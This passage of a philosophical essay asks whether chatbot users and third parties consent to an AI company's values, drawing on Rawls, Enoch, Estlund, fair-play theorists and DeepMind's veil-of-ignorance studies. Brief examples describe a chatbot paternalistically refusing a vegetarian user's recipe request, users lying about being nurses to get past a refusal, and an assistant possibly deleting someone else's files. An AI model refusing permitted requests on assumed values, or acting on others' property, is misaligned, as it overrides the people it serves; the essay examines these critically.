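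The second condition requires time to object and a known way of doing it. A month is probably long enough to decide about a change in the chatbot's stories. But Jones asked his board for objections, and a member who raised one might have kept the meeting on Thursday. If Ana can only accept the policy or leave, she can't object and remain a user. Simmons describes a similar case, in which a board member can object only by resigning and giving up company benefits. He thinks the member's silence would not be consent, because objecting would be unreasonably difficult and would harm her too much. Ana's situation may be less severe, since most people can give up a chatbot more easily than a seat on a board. Whether it meets the condition depends on whether the email told her how to object and whether objecting could achieve anything besides closing her account.

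The third condition is harder to meet than the date in the email suggests. If Ana decides to leave and logs in on 2 March only to download her old conversations, then by the company's wording she accepts the terms she is leaving to avoid. The company could prevent this by letting departing users collect their data without accepting anything. If it changes the terms without notice, it cannot meet the third condition at all, because users have no deadline to know about.

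Whether the fourth condition is met depends on how hard it is to leave. If Ana can close her account in two minutes from the same screen where she opened it, she has an easy way to refuse. If she has to phone an office that opens only on weekday mornings, the company is closer to making refusal unreasonably difficult. It also matters whether she can export her saved conversations and get a refund for the unused part of a subscription.

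Whether Ana's use meets the fifth condition depends on what she uses the chatbot for and what she could use instead. If she mostly asks for recipes and stories, leaving would harm her about as much as losing a lift to the station. A novelist who has planned three books with the chatbot would lose more, but the loss probably wouldn't count as extremely harmful. Ben's silence fails this condition even if he read and understood the whole email, because he could lose his job for objecting.

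If Ana's silence meets all five conditions, it counts as consent only to what the company put to her. But consent can cover consequences people did not foresee. In Horton's example, a mother who lets her son go to the theatre may also have consented to his coming home late, even if she thought the play finished earlier. The case would be different if he had misled her about the time.

In the same way, Ana may have accepted some refusals that she didn't expect. If the chatbot refuses to write a version of *Oliver Twist* in which the Artful Dodger retires rich, she cannot fairly complain that the company didn't mention that book. But if the email described the change only as an improvement to safety, the company misled her much as the son might have misled his mother. The company would also have to ask her separately before changing how the chatbot answers questions about immigration, because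 a notice about children in stories doesn't cover that.

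## Hypothetical consent as a substitute for agreement

The company might decide not to ask Ana about immigration. It could reason that the new answers are better, that any sensible person would prefer them, and that Ana would have said yes. This reasoning relies on what philosophers call hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under stated conditions, whether or not they gave it.

The argument would be very convenient for an AI company because it does not depend on anyone reading an email, and it also applies to people like Carla, who never had anything to click. The obvious difficulty is that neither Ana nor Carla has agreed to anything.

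### The unconscious patient

Hypothetical consent works most clearly in medicine. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and needs a blood transfusion to survive. Doctors normally need consent for a transfusion. This patient can't give it, but she would if she were awake, and it seems clear that the doctors may go ahead.

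One explanation is that the transfusion is good for her. Enoch tests this with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Survival would be just as good for her, and neither patient has agreed to anything. Yet giving her the blood seems more troubling, because she would have refused it. Enoch isn't sure that the doctors must let her die, but he is sure that what she would have said makes some moral difference.

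The first case is easy largely because the doctors can't ask the patient or wait, and they are deciding only about her treatment. The company can ask Ana whenever it likes, and its decision affects many other people. A closer comparison may be gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop, an example Enoch credits to Tom Dougherty. Some changes to a chatbot may be equally trivial, so asking first would bother people more than the changes themselves.

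### Rawls's original position

Political philosophers have used hypothetical consent on a much larger scale. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He calls this situation the original position, and the lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, people behind the veil do not know their race, gender, wealth, abilities, education or psychological dispositions, so they cannot tailor the principles to their own advantage.

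Rawls argues that people who did not know their own place in society would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach, and only if they benefit the worst-off members of society most.

Nobody has ever been in the original position, and Rawls did not think people literally choose to join a society. But he claimed that a society governed by the principles people would choose in that position "comes as close as a society can to being a voluntary scheme". Kant had used the social contract similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated it as an idea for thinking about a state's legitimacy rather than as an agreement to be governed.

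AI companies might borrow this method, and some of their behaviour documents already appeal to what people could accept. A company would ask which values people would choose for a chatbot without knowing whether they would be Ana, who uses it for fun; Ben, who has to use it at work; or Carla, whose rental application it assesses. Carla would count as much as Ana and Ben, which she does not under the terms of service.

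### No contract at all

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth much more. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

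*Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) gives a similar example. A man weeds someone's garden without being asked and then demands $25, arguing that she would have agreed to pay that much. Even if he is right, she doesn't owe him the money.

Dworkin also doubts that hypothetical consent adds anything to an argument. In his example, two people playing poker discover that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other expects to win it and refuses. The first player could reply that they would both have agreed to abandon it if they had discussed the possibility before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that abandoning the hand is fair. If the second player could show that it was unfair, he would not also have to answer the claim that he would have agreed to it.

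A company that claims Ana would have accepted its policy on stories faces the same problem. It presumably has a reason, for instance that stories in which young thieves prosper encourage children to steal. Ana can ask for evidence of that, and if the evidence is good, the company can use it to defend the policy. Telling her that a more thoughtful Ana would have agreed doesn't make up for poor evidence.

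### Justification without obligation

Stark accepts that hypothetical consent does not bind anyone, but thinks Rawls never needed it to. She separates whether political principles are justified from whether a particular person has to obey them. For example, the government of Canada may be legitimate, but an American in the United States has no duty to follow its laws. Stark uses hypothetical consent only to justify principles. Rawls based the duty to obey on a natural duty to support just institutions that exist and apply to us, although he had earlier appealed to fair play.

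Stark also answers the charge that hypothetical consent adds nothing. For Rawls, principles are just because people in the original position would choose them under fair conditions, whereas Dworkin's objection assumes that people would choose them because they are already just. Similarly, nobody can work out before a lottery which ticket ought to win, and the winning ticket is the right one because the draw was fair. Stark thinks a society whose members disagree about morality needs a method like this, because principles that depended on one group's moral views would give other people no reason to accept them.

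An AI company's users have equally varied views, so the company could use the method for the same reason. If its values passed, Ana might have a good reason to accept them, but that is different from accepting them. Stark gives the example of a patient who has good reasons to undergo surgery but does not want it. If the surgeon operates anyway, the operation is not voluntary. Stark calls principles that pass the test "legitimate", by which she means justified, and she explicitly denies that passing gives anyone a right to enforce them.

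The company could try to add Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions, and claim that users ought to support the company much as citizens ought to support a just court. The company would first have to be the kind of institution his principles cover. Rawls wrote them for what he called the basic structure of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports a dispute over whether this includes private companies. Some scholars limit it to institutions with legal powers of coercion, which would exclude AI companies. Others look at how profoundly an institution affects people's lives, so a company might qualify if people needed its chatbot to get housing or benefits.

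### Autonomy and the last word

Enoch goes further than Stark. He thinks that hypothetical consent can sometimes do what actual consent does, and make it permissible to treat someone in a way that would otherwise be wrong. To show this, he first sets out the case against it as an argument, which runs as follows for the unconscious patient:

1. The doctors may give her blood because she would consent.
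2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctors may give her blood because of those underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

Enoch is willing to grant the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. The patient might consent because she fears death, always obeys doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctors don't need to know which, as long as she would consent. He compares this to explanation in science. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but a biologist may only need to know that it dissolves.

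This reply works best when the imagined change in the person is small, such as waking the patient up or telling someone that a bridge is unsafe. It works less well when the person is imagined to be rational. Asking what Ana would accept if she were rational already involves asking what good reasons there are, and those reasons may justify the policy without appealing to her consent. A company therefore has a stronger argument if it claims that Ana would agree once she knew about a change to the policy than if it claims that any rational user would agree.

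For Enoch, one reason actual consent matters is that people should be able to live by commitments they identify with, a concern he calls nonalienation. He adds a third unconscious patient, who would refuse the transfusion because he is terrified of needles. This patient may see his fear as something to overcome, whereas the Christian Scientist sees her faith as part of who she is. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the frightened man, but that giving the Christian Scientist blood would be a kind of assault on her self, even though both would have refused.

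The other reason is sovereignty, or having the last word on certain matters. Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt at dinner because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but he is entitled to decide how much he eats. It doesn't matter what he would have decided under different conditions. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation but never the concern for sovereignty.

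Suppose Ana is a vegetarian and has often told the chatbot so. If the chatbot leaves meat out of a week's dinner plan without asking her, it respects a commitment she has. But if she asks for a beef stew recipe for her father's birthday and the chatbot refuses, on the grounds that a committed vegetarian wouldn't want one, the company is treating her as Enoch's daughter treats him. Hypothetical consent is therefore a better defence of defaults that Ana can change than of hard rules.

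Enoch thinks sovereignty is central in politics, and he calls hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority "hopeless". A dictator who governed in perfect harmony with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator. People whose dealings with one another depend on a company's rules may likewise want a say in those rules, even if they would have chosen the same ones.

### When refusing is wrong

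In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund asks what people would be wrong to refuse. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger after a plane crash to do as she says so that they can help the injured, and he refuses. Estlund thinks the refusal is wrong and therefore has no effect, so the passenger is under her authority just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

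Hagemeier (2022) explains Estlund's reasoning. In traditional theories, consent can be void, for example if a person gives it under duress or agrees to something highly immoral. The moral situation is then the same as if she had refused. But every refusal is effective in those theories, however bad the person's reasons. Estlund thinks a refusal should be void too if the person has no moral justification for it. The moral situation should then be the same as if she had consented.

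The symmetry is less neat than it looks, because voiding Ana's refusal would presumably not give the company permission. Voiding her consent puts the company back where it started, without her permission, and voiding her refusal should do the same.

People also seem to have a right to make some bad decisions. A woman who refuses out of spite to lend her brother her car for his wedding may be behaving badly, but he still has no right to take it. Enoch, citing Estlund, discusses sex as a case where no claim about what a person would have agreed to can override their refusal. A defender of normative consent therefore has to explain which wrongful refusals are void and which still count.

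Enoch suspects that normative consent is especially vulnerable to the argument about underlying reasons. The passengers need help and the flight attendant knows how to organise it. These facts may explain why the passenger should do as she says, without any appeal to consent he did not give.

Normative consent would do little to justify the company's policy on stories, because Ana does nothing wrong by rejecting it. It offers much better support for the rule against helping with a bomb, since a user who rejects that rule is probably wrong to do so. But the danger of bombs already justifies the rule. Even a user who ought to accept some safety rules might reasonably want someone other than the company to write them. If three equally capable flight attendants had survived the crash, it would be harder to show that the passenger was wrong to refuse one of them and help another.

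### Experiments with the veil

Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford have tested a version of the veil of ignorance on real people. Google DeepMind (2023) said the motive was the lack of consensus on a single set of values for AI. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee et al., 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions.

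Each participant joined a group of four in a tree-harvesting game and expected a bonus for every tree in their harvest. The other three players were computer programs, although in all but one of the studies the researchers described them as human. Some players had fields full of trees and others had sparse ones. The participant had to choose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had good fields, or help the worst-off. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to learn their own field first or to choose behind the veil.

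In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. In the first study, with 239 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice (the number who make it divided by the number who don't) by about 9.3, but the plausible range ran from 2.7 to 37.6. Two studies with about 890 participants each give better estimates of the effect, with odds 2.6 and 2.2 times as high.

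The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. The veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen the largest total harvest. When they stood to lose, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their choice.

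Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices made behind the veil, by the researchers' measure, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. But participants explained their choices only after making them and seeing the harvest, so some may have been justifying decisions they had made for other reasons.

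In Nautilus, the researchers describe the veil as a way to find principles that should be acceptable to everyone who deliberates without bias. Their veil hid much less than Rawls's. Participants did not know which field they would get, but they still knew their own religion, politics and tastes. That may be enough for dividing trees, since everyone in the game wanted more of them. But people who disagree about the shoplifting story disagree about what a good answer is, and hiding their place in a group would not remove that disagreement.

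PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) quotes the researchers as saying that how to decide fairly on values for technology is "still left open". All the participants in the first four studies, and probably in the fifth, lived in the United Kingdom, and the researchers wanted to see whether the results would hold in other cultures and for other uses of AI.

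### Who sets the test

In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so participants saw only charts of the results. The veil no longer had a clear effect. With 235 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that the wording of the options matters. A company that writes the options could influence what people accept.

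It could also leave out the option they would have liked best. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, but they cite earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues in which people behind a veil favoured a mixture that guaranteed everyone a minimum and made the total above it as large as possible.

*AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) shows how much depends on the theory behind the test. It compares the use of AI in public governance with the standards of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. Hobbes mostly wants order, Locke wants protection for natural rights, and Nozick wants voluntary exchange. Current practice falls short of all five standards, and Chung and Schiff propose a hybrid. If an AI company decides what goes into such a hybrid, it has as much discretion over the test as it had over the values.

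Even people who agree on the test can disagree about the result. Rawls expected people behind the veil to protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose the greatest overall benefit. Or several sets of values might pass, including both ways of handling the shoplifting story. The test would then rule out some values, such as contempt for a particular religion, without showing which of the remaining ones Ana should get.

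Hypothetical consent can show that a company's values are acceptable, but not who should choose among acceptable sets of values. Two parents may agree that any of three local schools would suit their daughter, but the head of one school cannot enrol her on that basis. Similarly, a company whose values pass this test has not shown that users would want it to choose those values, or to keep the power to change them next year.

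### Predicting what users would accept

A company could also train an AI model on Ana's past conversations and use it to predict whether she would accept a proposed change. The prediction would at least be about Ana, whereas people in the original position know nothing about her in particular.

Enoch allows that hypothetical consent can serve as evidence. He compares it to asking "What would Jesus do?", which can help a Christian decide how to act even if Jesus's example isn't what makes an act right. Similarly, a prediction that 95% of users would accept a change might be good evidence that the change is harmless. But the 95% would not have actually consented, and the prediction would also be a reason to expect the other 5% to object.

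The company would also have to decide what to predict. A model may correctly predict that Ana would click "I agree" only because she clicks "I agree" on everything. A model of her deeper commitments might produce a different prediction. Enoch describes an unconscious Christian Scientist who sincerely rejects transfusions but who, if he were awake, would lose his nerve and ask for one. Enoch does not know what the doctors should do, and even with a very accurate model of the patient, they would still have to decide whether to follow his religious beliefs or the request he would make out of fear.

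The company could learn how often the model's predictions were right by asking a sample of users, but a company that can ask a sample can usually ask Ana too. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil about a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Ana might likewise have agreed to the new answers on immigration and still be annoyed that the company didn't ask.

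## Fair play as a substitute for agreement

Ana has used the chatbot for a year and found it useful. Perhaps that puts her under an obligation whether or not she agreed to anything, just as the baseball player is obligated to accept the umpire's decisions. Such obligations rest on what philosophers call the principle of fair play, which holds that people who take the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe their share of its burdens.

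Suppose the company limits how many messages each user can send in the evening, when demand is highest, and Ana opens five accounts to get around the limit. Other users wait longer for answers because they follow the rule and she doesn't. If she knows about the limit, it hardly seems to matter whether she clicked a button accepting it.

### Hart and Rawls

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in a 1955 article. When people restrict their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. Officials may enforce the rules, but the members owe their obedience to one another. Hart thought this duty could arise without any voluntary act by the person who has it. Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights* explains that, for Hart, such duties restore equal freedom, because someone who ignores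 a rule that everyone else keeps has more freedom than they do.

Rawls gave a fuller version of the principle in 1964, and Simmons (1979) examines it in detail in *The Principle of Fair Play*. Rawls applied the principle only to just schemes that benefit everyone involved. He also required a person to have accepted the benefits, whereas Hart wrote only of people who "have benefited".

Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, reduces these accounts to five conditions:

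- the scheme has rules that set out each person's part;
- the scheme is reasonably just, and divides benefits and burdens fairly;
- keeping the rules costs people something or limits their freedom;
- the scheme benefits the person in question; and
- she has voluntarily accepted the benefits.

Tosi's main example is a train system with ticket machines but no barriers or inspectors. A passenger who walks past the machines and boards treats the other passengers unfairly, because their fares pay for his journey. Some philosophers think he tacitly agreed to pay by boarding. Tosi replies that there could hardly be a clearer sign that he does not agree to pay than walking past the machines. If Tosi is right, fair play can oblige people who have not consented. An AI company would need that kind of obligation if most of its users never really agreed to its terms.

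### Benefits that nobody asked for

Nozick rejects the principle of fair play. He imagines a neighbourhood of 365 people, some of whom set up a public address system and assign everyone a day to run it by playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. After 138 days, your turn comes. You have enjoyed listening, but you never agreed to take part and would rather keep the day for yourself. Nozick thinks you may refuse. He also thinks that someone who throws books into people's houses cannot then demand payment, even if the books are good.

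Simmons answers that you received these benefits without accepting them. He imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps him and injects him with an experimental drug that makes him much stronger and more intelligent. Simmons benefits from the injection, but it would be absurd to say he accepted it.

In another of Simmons's examples, neighbours dig a public well because their tap water is polluted. One resident refuses to take any part, but once the well is finished he starts taking water from it. He has to fetch the water, so he has accepted the benefit, and Simmons thinks he now owes the others a share of the work.

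Ana's use of the chatbot is much more like fetching water than overhearing a loudspeaker. She has to open the app and type a question, and the company can close her account if she breaks the rules. Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, calls goods of this kind excludable and thinks the principle applies to them with little trouble. Ben is a harder case because his employer makes him use the chatbot, so he may not have accepted its benefits willingly. Carla has accepted nothing, and any benefit goes to the letting agent who asks about her.

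Ana must also have accepted the benefits knowingly, and it is less clear that she has. *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (Song, 2012) explains that, for Simmons, a person has to understand that the benefits come from a cooperative scheme. Simmons doubted that most citizens meet this condition, partly because many think of public services as something they buy from the government with their taxes. Ana probably thinks of the chatbot, correctly, as something she gets from a company.

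Song thinks Simmons was too pessimistic about citizens. He cites a survey in which more than 95% of Americans agreed that their form of government was still the best for them, and treats such support as evidence that they accept its benefits willingly. An AI company could conduct a similar survey, but even if 95% of its users were delighted with the chatbot, that would not show that they thought they were cooperating with anyone.

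### Goods that people cannot do without

Klosko answers Nozick differently. He notices that Nozick's examples all involve things of little value, such as music and clean streets, and he thinks our reaction changes when the good is indispensable. Suppose hostile neighbours surround a small territory and announce that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants organise compulsory military service, but one man would rather not serve. He never asked for protection and cannot avoid receiving it. Klosko thinks the man still has to serve, because he would otherwise be relying on everyone else's sacrifices for something he could not live without.

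Klosko requires that the scheme's benefits clearly outweigh its burdens for the community, and that it distribute both fairly. One of his milder examples is a drought in a farming region, where people have to stop watering their lawns and take showers instead of baths to save the crop. A resident who wants a bath is bound by these restrictions even if he never agreed to them.

A chatbot does not fit this argument well. The company can exclude people from it, and Ana could do without help with recipes. If she also uses it for letters, holiday plans and tax questions, the company might argue that these uses together are indispensable. Klosko rejects a similar argument about governments. He thinks that if it is wrong to make someone contribute to one thing she can do without, it is worse to make her contribute to several.

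Protection from the misuse of AI fits Klosko's argument much better. If chatbots could teach anyone to make a bomb, everyone would be in more danger, and nobody can exclude Carla from the safety that results when people do not use them that way. Under Klosko's argument, everyone might therefore have a duty to support rules against such misuse, even people who have never accepted any terms. But people already have a duty not to help with bombings. Some critics make the same point about Klosko's own examples. They suspect that the inhabitant of the threatened territory ought to serve mainly because his neighbours' lives are at stake, rather than because they protect him.

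Klosko allows a scheme that supplies indispensable goods to add optional ones. A government that protects its citizens may also make them pay for road repairs, provided the scheme as a whole remains fair and its benefits outweigh its burdens. This argument relies on citizens already owing support to the government that protects them, so it is harder to apply to an AI company that wants to add its policy on shoplifting stories to its rule about bombs. The company provides only a small part of anyone's protection from bombs, and refusing to help make one is closer to a duty of its own than to a service for which people owe it something in return.

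### Whether customers cooperate

Two people who buy bread from the same bakery each pay the baker but do not cooperate with each other. If Ana and the other users are like these customers, fair play does not apply, however much they benefit.

Simmons would probably see them that way. According to Song, Simmons thinks the people in a cooperative scheme must share a plan or purpose and be conscious of cooperating, so he doubts that even whole countries qualify. Song considers this too demanding, since tennis players are trying to beat each other, yet one who cheats is still being unfair. Song thinks it is enough that a scheme produces benefits and requires people to do their part, and that they know this and willingly take the benefits. Someone who takes the benefits without doing her part is making an exception of herself.

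It does not seem to matter that a company owns the service. Tosi discusses a version of the well that belongs to one person. Someone who takes water without permission may owe the owner compensation for violating his property rights, but that would not be a duty of fair play. If the owner had opened the well to anyone who followed certain rules, Tosi thinks people who took the water would have a fair-play duty to follow them.

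Customers can also cooperate in some respects and not in others. Swimmers at a private pool cooperate by keeping to the slow and fast lanes, because each gives up some freedom and all of them swim more easily. Ana and the other users cooperate in the same way when they observe the evening message limit. But the swimmers don't cooperate in choosing the colour of the pool's tiles. The chatbot's views on immigration are more like the tiles, since users receive them without doing anything for one another.

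### Who bears the burdens

The users who follow the company's usage rules bear the most obvious burden. They wait their turn in the evening and do not use the chatbot to send spam, even when they could get away with it. If Ana owes restraint to anyone, she owes it to these users.

Other users may contribute their conversations. If the company trains later models on them, users who share give up some privacy, and everyone may get better answers. Suppose Ana opts out in her settings but still benefits from the improved model. Tosi holds that playing fair means following the rules of the scheme, so if the rules let users keep their conversations out of training, Ana is not free riding, though it might be generous of her to share.

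Ana may also benefit from the work of people who wrote the text the model learned from, such as a cook who posted a soup recipe online in 2009. But the cook was not taking part in a scheme to build a chatbot. Song reports that Simmons excludes cases in which people produce a benefit by accident, without knowing that their actions fit together. He also excludes cases in which people help others out of charity and would be horrified if anyone felt obliged to repay them. Ronald Dworkin similarly argued, and Tosi accepts, that someone who stops to listen to a street musician and leaves without paying may be selfish but has not violated an obligation.

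If writers did belong to the scheme, the company would owe more than Ana. Simmons suggests that a person's fair share of the burdens depends on her share of the benefits, and the company has presumably gained far more from the cook's recipe than Ana has from one bowl of soup. But owing something to the cook could hardly give the company a right over Ana.

### What payment settles

Ana might reply that she pays a subscription and owes nobody anything else. That is a good answer to a demand for more money, but a poor excuse for breaking the rules. A train passenger who has bought a ticket still has to keep his clothes on. Tosi, who gives this example, points out that the passenger may have agreed with the train company to follow such rules and also owe it to his fellow passengers to follow them.

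Ana also cannot break the evening limit and make up for it in some other way, such as giving money to charity. Tosi compares this to breaking a contract and offering something of equal value instead. Someone who has agreed to paint a fence cannot send flowers instead. If the company sold a more expensive plan with a higher limit, Ana could buy it and send more messages, but only because the rules allowed it.

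Payment seems to settle what Ana owes for the answers themselves. A theatregoer who has paid for a ticket should keep quiet during the play, out of fairness to the rest of the audience. But she owes the director nothing more for staging it, including support for his choice of plays next season. If Ana uses a free version, she may owe even less, unless the rules require something in return.

### An assistant that relies on honesty

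The fair play argument is most plausible for an assistant that millions of people use and that is safe only because most of them don't misuse it. For example, a chatbot might give frank answers about dangerous doses of common drugs to anyone who claims to be a nurse. This works because most people who make that claim are telling the truth. If enough people lied, the company would have to check everyone's identity or stop answering such questions.

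Ana is writing a detective story and wants to know how much of a drug would kill the victim, so she tells the chatbot that she is a nurse. Her lie harms nobody, since the answer goes into the story, and one more liar will not make the company stop believing users who say they are nurses. It still seems unfair, because other people who are curious about poisons tell the truth and go without an answer. If they all lied too, the company would change its policy and Ana would not get her answer either.

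Simmons has an example that supports this judgement. A community bans watering lawns in the evening to preserve water pressure, although the pressure would stay the same if half the residents watered. A resident who secretly waters his lawn does no damage, but he takes advantage of neighbours who keep the rule in good faith. Klosko, in *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law*, makes a similar point about a driver who does not repair the device that cleans her car's exhaust. Nobody could detect the effect on the air, but most other drivers would like to save the repair money too.

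Fair play explains why a harmless user like Ana should follow the usage rule even if she never agreed to it. The principle isn't needed to show that asking about doses in order to poison somebody is wrong, because that would be wrong without the rule.

The duty has limits. For Klosko, more important considerations can override duties of this kind, so a mother whose child has just swallowed some pills may claim to be a nurse if that is the quickest way to get an answer. The scheme also has to be fair. If the chatbot regularly disbelieved nurses who wrote in imperfect English, those nurses would get less out of the scheme and, on Simmons's view, owe less to it.

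### The right to make the rules

Somebody has to decide which questions the assistant will answer on a user's word. So far the argument has concerned Ana's duties, but she could have a duty to follow one rule even if the company had no right to make the next one. In *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy*, Tosi (2015) argues that fair play can give state officials a right to rule, which he understands as the power to change what other people are obliged to do.

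The philosopher William Edmundson had argued that it could not. Suppose a government sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, but drivers have settled on 65. Edmundson thinks fairness then requires people to drive at 65. Even if drivers had settled on 55, the duty would come from their behavior, not the government's announcement. Officials could only make suggestions and hope people adopted them.

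Tosi replies that complex schemes have rules about their own rules, including who may change them. People who take the benefits of such a scheme owe it to one another to accept these rules too. A new speed limit can therefore bind drivers as soon as officials announce it, before it has benefited anyone, as long as the scheme as a whole stays fair and its benefits outweigh its burdens. Tosi allows that members might share the power to change the rules, but he does not require it.

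This is probably the most useful argument that fair play offers an AI company. If the company's terms let it change the usage rules, and the scheme is otherwise fair, Ana might have to follow a new rule about nurses even though she preferred the old one and never agreed to either. The company would have some authority over her, much as the manager of the swimming pool has authority to change the lanes. Klosko might grant it less. In *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, he connects authority with a right to substitute one's own judgement for other people's, and his fairness argument for that authority relies on goods that people cannot do without.

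Even on Tosi's account, the authority covers only what users have to do for one another. Most of a chatbot's values are not rules about that. When the company changes how the chatbot discusses immigration, Ana gets different answers, but she doesn't have to do anything new or take on a burden that she could leave to somebody else. If she rewords her question to get the old answer, no other user has to wait longer or give anything up.

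The policy on shoplifting stories is less clear, because the company could make it a usage rule by forbidding users to get around the refusal. A dispute between Tosi and the philosopher Michael Huemer bears on whether Ana would then have to comply. Huemer imagines a lifeboat taking on water, where most passengers want a man called Bob to devise a plan. Bob tells everyone to bail out the water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with belts and pay $50 to Sally, who helped him get elected. Huemer thinks fairness requires a passenger only to bail. On his view, Ana would have to observe the policy on stories only if it helped produce something users share, such as a safer service.

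Tosi thinks people sometimes have a duty to follow useless rules. Passengers in a sinking boat, for example, may disagree about what will save it, and some may refuse to bail unless the others promise to pray. If nobody could take on a duty to do things they considered pointless, everyone might drown.

This is a persuasive account of why people who have to live together put up with one another's rules, but it does less to justify the company's rule about stories. The passengers are compromising with one another, and most of them wanted Bob in charge, whereas Ana and the other users have made no such bargain over the shoplifting story. If some users had accepted a rule about drug doses only because others accepted one about stories, Ana might owe it to them to keep both. But the company wrote the rule about stories by itself, and the users who dislike it got nothing from anyone in exchange.

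## Whether users can consent for people who never agreed

Ana may have accepted the chatbot's values, or may at least owe something to its other users, but Carla has done nothing to accept those values or take on such an obligation. To show that anyone agreed to let the chatbot judge Carla's rental application, the company can point only to the letting agent and users like Ana.

### Whose rights consent can change

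People can validly consent only to what they have the right to refuse. Ana can let a plumber into her own kitchen but not into Carla's, because she has no right to keep him out of Carla's. The number of people agreeing doesn't change this, so even a million users who accept an AI system's terms of service can't consent for someone who never agreed.

People sometimes consent on behalf of others. A solicitor can accept an offer for a client because the client chose the solicitor, and a parent can agree to a child's operation because the child is too young to decide. Neither reason applies to Carla, who is a competent adult and has never met Ana.

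Contract law has a matching rule called privity of contract. In general, a contract imposes duties only on the people who made it. If Ana and Ben sign an agreement that Carla will paint Ben's fence, Carla doesn't have to paint it. Many legal systems let two people give a third a benefit, as when a man takes out life insurance that pays his sister, but the insurer cannot make the sister pay the premiums. An AI company could make the letting agent promise that he has Carla's permission to share her details. If he lies, he breaks his contract with the company, but Carla still hasn't agreed to share them.

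Locke relied on the same limit to explain how governments could begin. In section 95 of the *Second Treatise*, he writes that any number of people may form a political community because "it injures not the freedom of the rest". The others stay as they were, without a common government. The majority can decide for every member of the community, but only because each member agreed to join. For example, a village council set up by ten families can tax those families but not an eleventh that refused to join.

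By this reasoning, a company and its users need nobody else's permission as long as their arrangement leaves outsiders as free as before. Ana's shoplifting story clearly meets this condition. The letting agent's question is harder, because Carla once had to satisfy only him and may now also have to satisfy the company's standards.

Locke's test, that an agreement must leave other people free, could refer to their opportunities or to their rights. If the villagers buy all the firewood, the family up the hill has fewer opportunities but the same rights. If Locke had meant opportunities, hardly any agreement would pass, since even a marriage leaves everyone else with fewer people to marry. It makes more sense to read him as talking about rights. On that reading, the company has to ask whether its choices affect any of Carla's rights.

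### How a company's choices reach Carla

A choice about the chatbot's values can reach Carla in at least four ways:

- **Content made about her.** A former boyfriend asks for a realistic picture of Carla drunk at work. The company has to decide whether its chatbot will make such pictures of private people.
- **Decisions made about her.** The letting agent asks whether she looks reliable, and the answer depends on what the model treats as a warning sign.
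- **Actions taken on her property or accounts.** Some assistants can send emails, move files and buy things. Carla keeps her holiday photographs in an online folder that she shares with a cousin, who asks his assistant to free up some space. Whether it deletes them depends partly on how careful the company has made it with other people's belongings.
- **Slow effects on shared language, culture and politics.** If millions of people let the chatbot draft their letters, its idea of a polite refusal or a balanced argument may spread to people who never use it.

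Even Carla's own consent might not cover content about her. *Can AI be Consentful?* gives the example of an actor who records his voice for audiobooks. A model trained on the recordings could imitate him endorsing a politician or giving financial advice, and he could not have considered every such use when he agreed. If he changes his mind, his voice's influence is hard to remove from the trained model. A system can also work out things that people never disclosed, as when the retailer Target inferred from shopping habits which customers were pregnant. Carla might be happy to tell a letting agent about a gap in her employment, but not want a chatbot to guess from it that she was ill.

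Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy in decision-making as a relation between a particular decision-maker and the person subject to the decision. The company would therefore have to justify its power to Carla, whatever it had arranged with the letting agent. They think automation often creates new relations of this kind by bringing in outside experts. Their example is Northpointe, whose COMPAS tool scores defendants before trial. Northpointe gained influence over detention that the state had previously held.

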